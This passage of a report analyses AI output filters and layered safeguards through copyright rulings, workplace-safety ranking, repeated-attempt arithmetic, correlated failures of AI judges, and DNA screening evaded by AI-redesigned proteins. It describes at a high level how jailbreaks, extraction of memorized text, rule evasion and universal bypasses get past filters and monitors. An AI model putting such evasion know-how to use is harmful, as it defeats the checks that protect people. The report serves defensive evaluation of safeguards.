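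If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy even if it has memorized nothing. Neither a filter nor successful unlearning would then help its developer, but hosting the model abroad might. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability AI brings the weights into the United Kingdom only when people download them. The weights behind its web service stay on foreign servers, so that service would presumably not infringe.

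### Filters as a defense in American courts

American law allows some copying without permission as fair use, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and on whether it harms the market for the original, so a model's outputs matter even in a lawsuit about training. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books, but still held that training on the books was fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent that. Alsup compared this to the limits Google places on how much of a scanned book people can read in its search results. He added that if infringing outputs did reach users, the authors could bring a different case.

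Alsup accepted output filtering more fully than any other judge discussed here, but he didn't have to decide whether the filter worked, because the plaintiffs had not disputed it. Half a year later, researchers extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues argue that such failures undermine fair-use rulings that depend on adequate safeguards. This is a strong argument against assuming that safeguards generally work, but it doesn't show that any plaintiff in *Bartz* lost a sale.

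Anthropic also lost part of the case. It had downloaded millions of pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, and Alsup held that fair use did not cover this, even though the public never had access to the library. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not the models. The settlement was for obtaining and keeping the books, which no output filter could have affected.

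Memorized text may also help show where a developer got its books. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the runs of words they had extracted from GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek. About 90 percent of the runs longer than 150 words appeared in neither collection, while 80 of the 81 books were in known pirate libraries. This evidence is only circumstantial, but a filter that hides memorized text also keeps this evidence from authors.

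In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, the judge likewise treated memorization as a question about outputs. Taylor Wessing (2025) observes that he never analyzed whether the weights were copies. He asked whether Meta's model could reproduce enough of the plaintiffs' books to harm their sales, and found little evidence that it could. The plaintiffs' expert could not extract more than about 50 words from any of their books. Other researchers recovered almost an entire Harry Potter novel from a Llama model, but both results can be correct because memorization varies so much between books.

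In January 2025, before any ruling on fair use, a judge approved an agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers suing it over song lyrics. Anthropic would keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models, and it had to respond when the publishers reported failures. The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic could keep the lyrics in its weights. The publishers also asked for an order barring Anthropic from using their lyrics for training while the case continued, but the judge refused in March 2025 because they had not shown that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

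In the United States, a developer can infringe copyright even if its tool doesn't show users the copied material. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a service owned by Thomson Reuters. The tool showed users court decisions, not Westlaw's summaries of them. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court still upheld the finding of infringement on September 29, 2026. Blocking copied text would not have changed the fact that Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw.

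### How good a filter has to be

Where the law concerns release, a court still has to decide how many failures to tolerate. The EU's Court of Justice may soon do so in its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company claims that Google's Gemini chatbot infringed its rights by reusing its news articles. The advisory *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (November 3, 2026) recommends that the judges not answer the questions about training, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on these articles. If the judges agree, they will not settle the dispute over memorization that arose in Munich.

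The rest of the opinion concerns articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that, in Szpunar's view, a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, but it may not get around a paywall or a block on automated access, or follow the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. The publisher's main example probably fails this test. Gemini was asked to summarize an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and it invented a pool and gave its measurements.

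Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such copying is part of its business model, or if it fails to take the precautions expected of a diligent operator. This standard doesn't require a perfect filter, but Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that the opinion doesn't specify the precautions. He suggests instructions against quoting, limits on the length of copied passages, and a comparison of each answer with the original article. The judges had begun deliberating by early November but had not set a date for their ruling.

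## What this implies for protecting against hazards with filters

Szpunar's opinion leaves open which precautions a diligent operator would take. In the general ranking of precautions used in workplace safety, a filter comes third.

### Why removing a hazard ranks above guarding against it

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US public health agency, lists five kinds of protection in order of preference. In a workshop that cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent, they might be:

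1. **Elimination:** change the process so that the parts need no cleaning.
2. **Substitution:** use a less toxic cleaner.
3. **Engineering controls:** keep the solvent in a ventilated cabinet.
4. **Administrative controls:** train the workers and limit their time near the solvent.
5. **Personal protective equipment:** give them gloves and respirators.

For a language model, keeping dangerous text out of the training data corresponds to elimination. A safety classifier is an engineering control, like the cabinet, and vetting customers is an administrative one.

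The guide puts elimination first because a hazard that is gone can't harm anyone, whereas training and respirators protect workers only while people keep using them correctly. Elimination is often hard to fit into an existing process, but at the design stage it may be the simplest and cheapest option.

It is also easier to keep hazardous knowledge out of a language model than to remove it after training. Filtering the data before training takes little compute, but a developer with a finished model has to retrain it or trust unlearning to remove the knowledge.

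Filters fare better on the point about human effort. According to the CDC, good engineering controls need little action from users and prevent them from interfering. A classifier on a hosted model meets both conditions, but one shipped with an open-weight model does not. However, the solvent cabinet protects workers who don't want to breathe the fumes, while the classifier has to stop people who are trying to get past it. A long record without accidents is therefore much better evidence that the cabinet works than that the classifier does.

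Elimination also achieves less for knowledge than for solvents, because a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

The biggest difference is that the workshop wants clean parts and has no use for the solvent, while a vaccine researcher needs to know how viruses infect cells. The guide warns that substitutes can bring new risks, and a model without this knowledge may bring some too. Amer and colleagues describe a security tool that withholds an unfamiliar approach someone needed to recognize a weakness. Their example concerns filters, which a provider can lift for a customer it trusts, but removing the knowledge would withhold the approach from everyone.

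The ranking is therefore a good default for dangerous knowledge that few people need. If many people need the knowledge, a filter may be better, as long as it stops enough of the misuse.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a filter misses a share p of harmful attempts, and n attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a filter misses 1 in 10,000 attempts, someone who tries 100 times has about a 1 percent chance of getting past it at least once, and someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance. To keep the chance at 1 percent over 10,000 attempts, the provider would need a filter that misses about one in a million.

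Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a request gains nothing if the filter always gives it the same verdict, while someone who learns from each block is more likely to get through than the formula predicts.

The miss rate also depends on the attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a safety classifier around a small open-weight model. One automated attack succeeded 3 percent of the time, while another succeeded 19 percent of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A provider who had tested only the first attack would have underestimated the second attack's success rate by a factor of about six.

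### Harms that add up and harms that need one miss

Suppose scammers make 10,000 requests for fraudulent e-mails, and the filter misses 1 in 10,000. On average one e-mail gets through, so the filter prevents 99.99 percent of the harm. Now suppose someone makes 10,000 attempts to get Susan's phone number through an equally good filter. He needs to succeed only once, and he has a 63 percent chance of doing so. If he gets the number and posts it online, nobody can recall it, and blocking later requests hardly helps her.

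A provider can reasonably judge a filter by its average miss rate for harms like the scam e-mails, but for a secret it has to consider the chance that the filter will miss even once while the model is in use.

Filters have an advantage against projects that need many answers, but they lose it when someone finds a universal jailbreak. The 0.6 percent chance of success in Sharma and colleagues' ten-step example assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If a single jailbreak unblocks either all ten steps or none, and works 60 percent of the time, the attacker's chance of success is 60 percent.

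### Two layers that miss the same cases

Developers often respond to imperfect filters by using several, an approach called defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. If two filters each miss 1 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.01 percent of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing.

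Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for the cases in between:

**joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For two filters that each miss 1 percent, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a joint miss rate of 0.11 percent, eleven times the rate for independent filters. At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second filter only about halves the misses.

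Engineers who protect particle accelerators have the same problem. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, adds a term q for events that disable both barriers at once:

**joint failure = q + (1 − q) · p₁p₂**

If one attack in a thousand defeats both filters for the same reason, both will fail on at least 0.1 percent of attacks, however much the provider improves each filter against other attacks. Some of the accelerator's protections avoid this problem by acting on different physical quantities, such as pressure and oxygen.

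In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how independent AI safeguards are of one another. The test used 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might take on a computer. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for fixed patterns. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed separately | Expected joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
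|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge were close to independent, while adding a second judge only halved the misses. Yang also found that a safeguard's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

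Nobody in this test was trying to evade the safeguards, and the developers had tuned the rules on some of the same material. The rules missed 52.9 percent of a separate set of unfamiliar cases. An attacker who knew the rules could write actions that match none of them, so the 1.3 percent figure doesn't estimate how well they would protect against an attacker.

Similar safeguards may fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors also overlap, and that they overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. If two language models judge outputs, replacing both with better ones may therefore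 make their errors more similar.

Checking a model's activations instead of its answers doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), probes reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. They did so by being more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. But Cunningham and colleagues had found that Anthropic's probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes, so a provider has to test each combination.

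Attackers make it harder to measure whether safeguards fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded against each. They also repeatedly attacked the model without safeguards, and the successes in different runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that correlation. The safeguards did not fail independently, but much of the overlap arose because the model answered some requests more readily than others. The models were small and several years old, so the numbers may not apply to current systems.

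Adding layers also adds false alarms, because a request has to pass every layer. Two filters that each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless requests will together block up to 2 percent. Based on measurements of each safeguard alone, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have expected their seven safeguards to refuse 60 percent of harmless test requests, but together the safeguards refused 83 percent. Fable's safety margin shows that a provider may accept many false alarms, but hardly anyone would use a chatbot that refused so often.

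### Bans, rate limits and patches

A provider can also protect a secret by reducing the number of attempts, without making the filter more accurate. If the provider closes an account after ten blocked requests and the filter's miss rate is 1 in 10,000, an attacker needs about a thousand accounts for a 63 percent chance of success. If a new account costs $50, an attacker with $30,000 can buy 600 accounts and has a 45 percent chance. If identity checks raise the price to $500, he can buy 60, and his chance falls to about 6 percent.

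A rate limit mainly delays an attacker. At 100 requests a day per account, 10,000 attempts take 100 days on one account or ten days on ten. The delay is useful if the provider discovers the attack and patches the filter in the meantime.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a provider could patch its defenses after seeing one successful example of each of several kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote a thousand imitations of each kind, and the researchers retrained an input filter on them. This cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests. But the researchers assumed that the provider could recognize a successful jailbreak after the fact, and a careful attacker may go unnoticed.

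Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, express all these measures as time that an attacker loses. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. When a real provider would have banned them, they keep their accounts but the researchers add time to their score. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get past the identity checks. If someone needs r answers and could use Q of them a day, then

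**P_with( r/Q + E(r) ) = P_without( r/Q )**

where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards and P is the chance that the project succeeds after a given time, with or without them. Suppose that a project needs 100 answers at ten a day, and that evasion takes another 90 days. After 100 days, the attacker has the same chance of success that he would have had after ten days without safeguards. Many people would give up first, and the model includes an estimate of how long they persist.

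Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, because novices would need a long time to finish a harmful project. A developer who could respond within a month would therefore be fast enough. The researchers call the parameters highly uncertain and add that such an argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

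In June 2026, Anthropic repaired Fable in less than three weeks, which would meet the one-month limit, but Amazon's researchers had written a report about the bypass. Anthropic has since announced a team that monitors the main channels for such reports around the clock, which speeds up the response only if someone reports the bypass.

### Screening orders for DNA

A filter can match a fixed string without error, but people usually care about what a text means. DNA order screening has a similar problem, and researchers have measured the effect of new tools that make it easier to "reword" a sequence.

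Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. Each sequence determines a chain of amino acids that folds into a protein, and different chains can fold into similar shapes. Screening software compares each order with known sequences from toxins and dangerous organisms. The software works well on the sequences it was designed for. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool tested detected more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern.

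Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft wondered whether AI design tools could rewrite a dangerous protein so that screening software no longer recognized it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested the idea on computers, without making any of the proteins, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They generated 76,080 variants of 72 proteins and sent them to the developers of four screening tools, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

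Some of the tools could not reliably detect the variants. The developers patched their software before the researchers made the weakness public. An earlier version of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the patched tools still missed an average of about 3 percent of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work.

The missed variants might not have worked. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* tested the method in a laboratory on harmless proteins and found that common design tools from early 2024 could not reliably rewrite a given protein. Those tools are now nearly three years old, so the result offers limited reassurance about newer ones.

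A buyer might also order a gene in short pieces, much as a chatbot user might ask for a forbidden program one function at a time. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that two of the four patched tools still detected such pieces well, and that the other two improved after upgrades. But all four rely on resemblance to known sequences, so the researchers expect this kind of screening to fail if design tools learn to make working proteins with very little resemblance. Software that instead predicts what a sequence does is not ready for use.

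The patches restored most of the protection against the design tools of the time, just as patching a classifier restores most of its protection against known jailbreaks. Horvitz said that this was about what the sequence does as well as how it looks.

DNA companies have one advantage over chatbot providers because each attempt exposes the buyer. Besides screening the sequence, they can check who is ordering and why, and a suspicious order leads to further review. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes customer checks as an independent safeguard, but not a substitute for screening. A more accurate filter still can't close some gaps in the system. AIChE notes that screening is voluntary and that some companies sell machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

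Screening also provides a second layer behind a language model's filter. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot may still need materials from a company that checks orders. Because the filter is applied to conversations and the screening to orders, they should fail together less often than two classifiers applied to the same conversation. But they are not fully independent, because a person who gets past the filter might use the model to look for ways around the screening.

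### When filtering is enough

The table assumes that the provider runs the model, except in the last row.

| Condition | What a filter does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers an exact string, and disguised versions do no harm | Suffices | Amer and colleagues proved that an error-free filter exists for lists of banned phrases |
| The hazard is a specified action that a monitor can always see and stop | Suffices | Amer and colleagues proved that an error-free monitor exists |
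| Harm grows with the number of misses, and few users try to evade the filter | Often suffices | MemFree cut exact copies from more than 12,000 to four when nobody tried to evade it |
| The harm takes weeks of help, and the provider can ban users and patch weaknesses | Helps | Peng and colleagues blocked most new variants after one example; Clymer and colleagues modeled the time this buys |
| A second layer checks something different | Helps | Rules and an AI judge jointly missed 1.3% of Yang's cases, close to the rate for independent layers |
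| A second layer is a similar AI model | Helps less than multiplication suggests | Two AI judges jointly missed 5.2% in the same test, against 1.1% if independent |
| The same hazard can take many forms | Helps until new forms appear | Patched DNA screening caught 97% of the likelier-functional variants, but depends on resemblance to known sequences |
| One disclosure completes the harm, and attempts are cheap | Fails | A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 63% chance of a miss in 10,000 independent attempts |
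| The attacker has the weights | Fails | Rando and colleagues found that users could trivially disable Stable Diffusion's filter |
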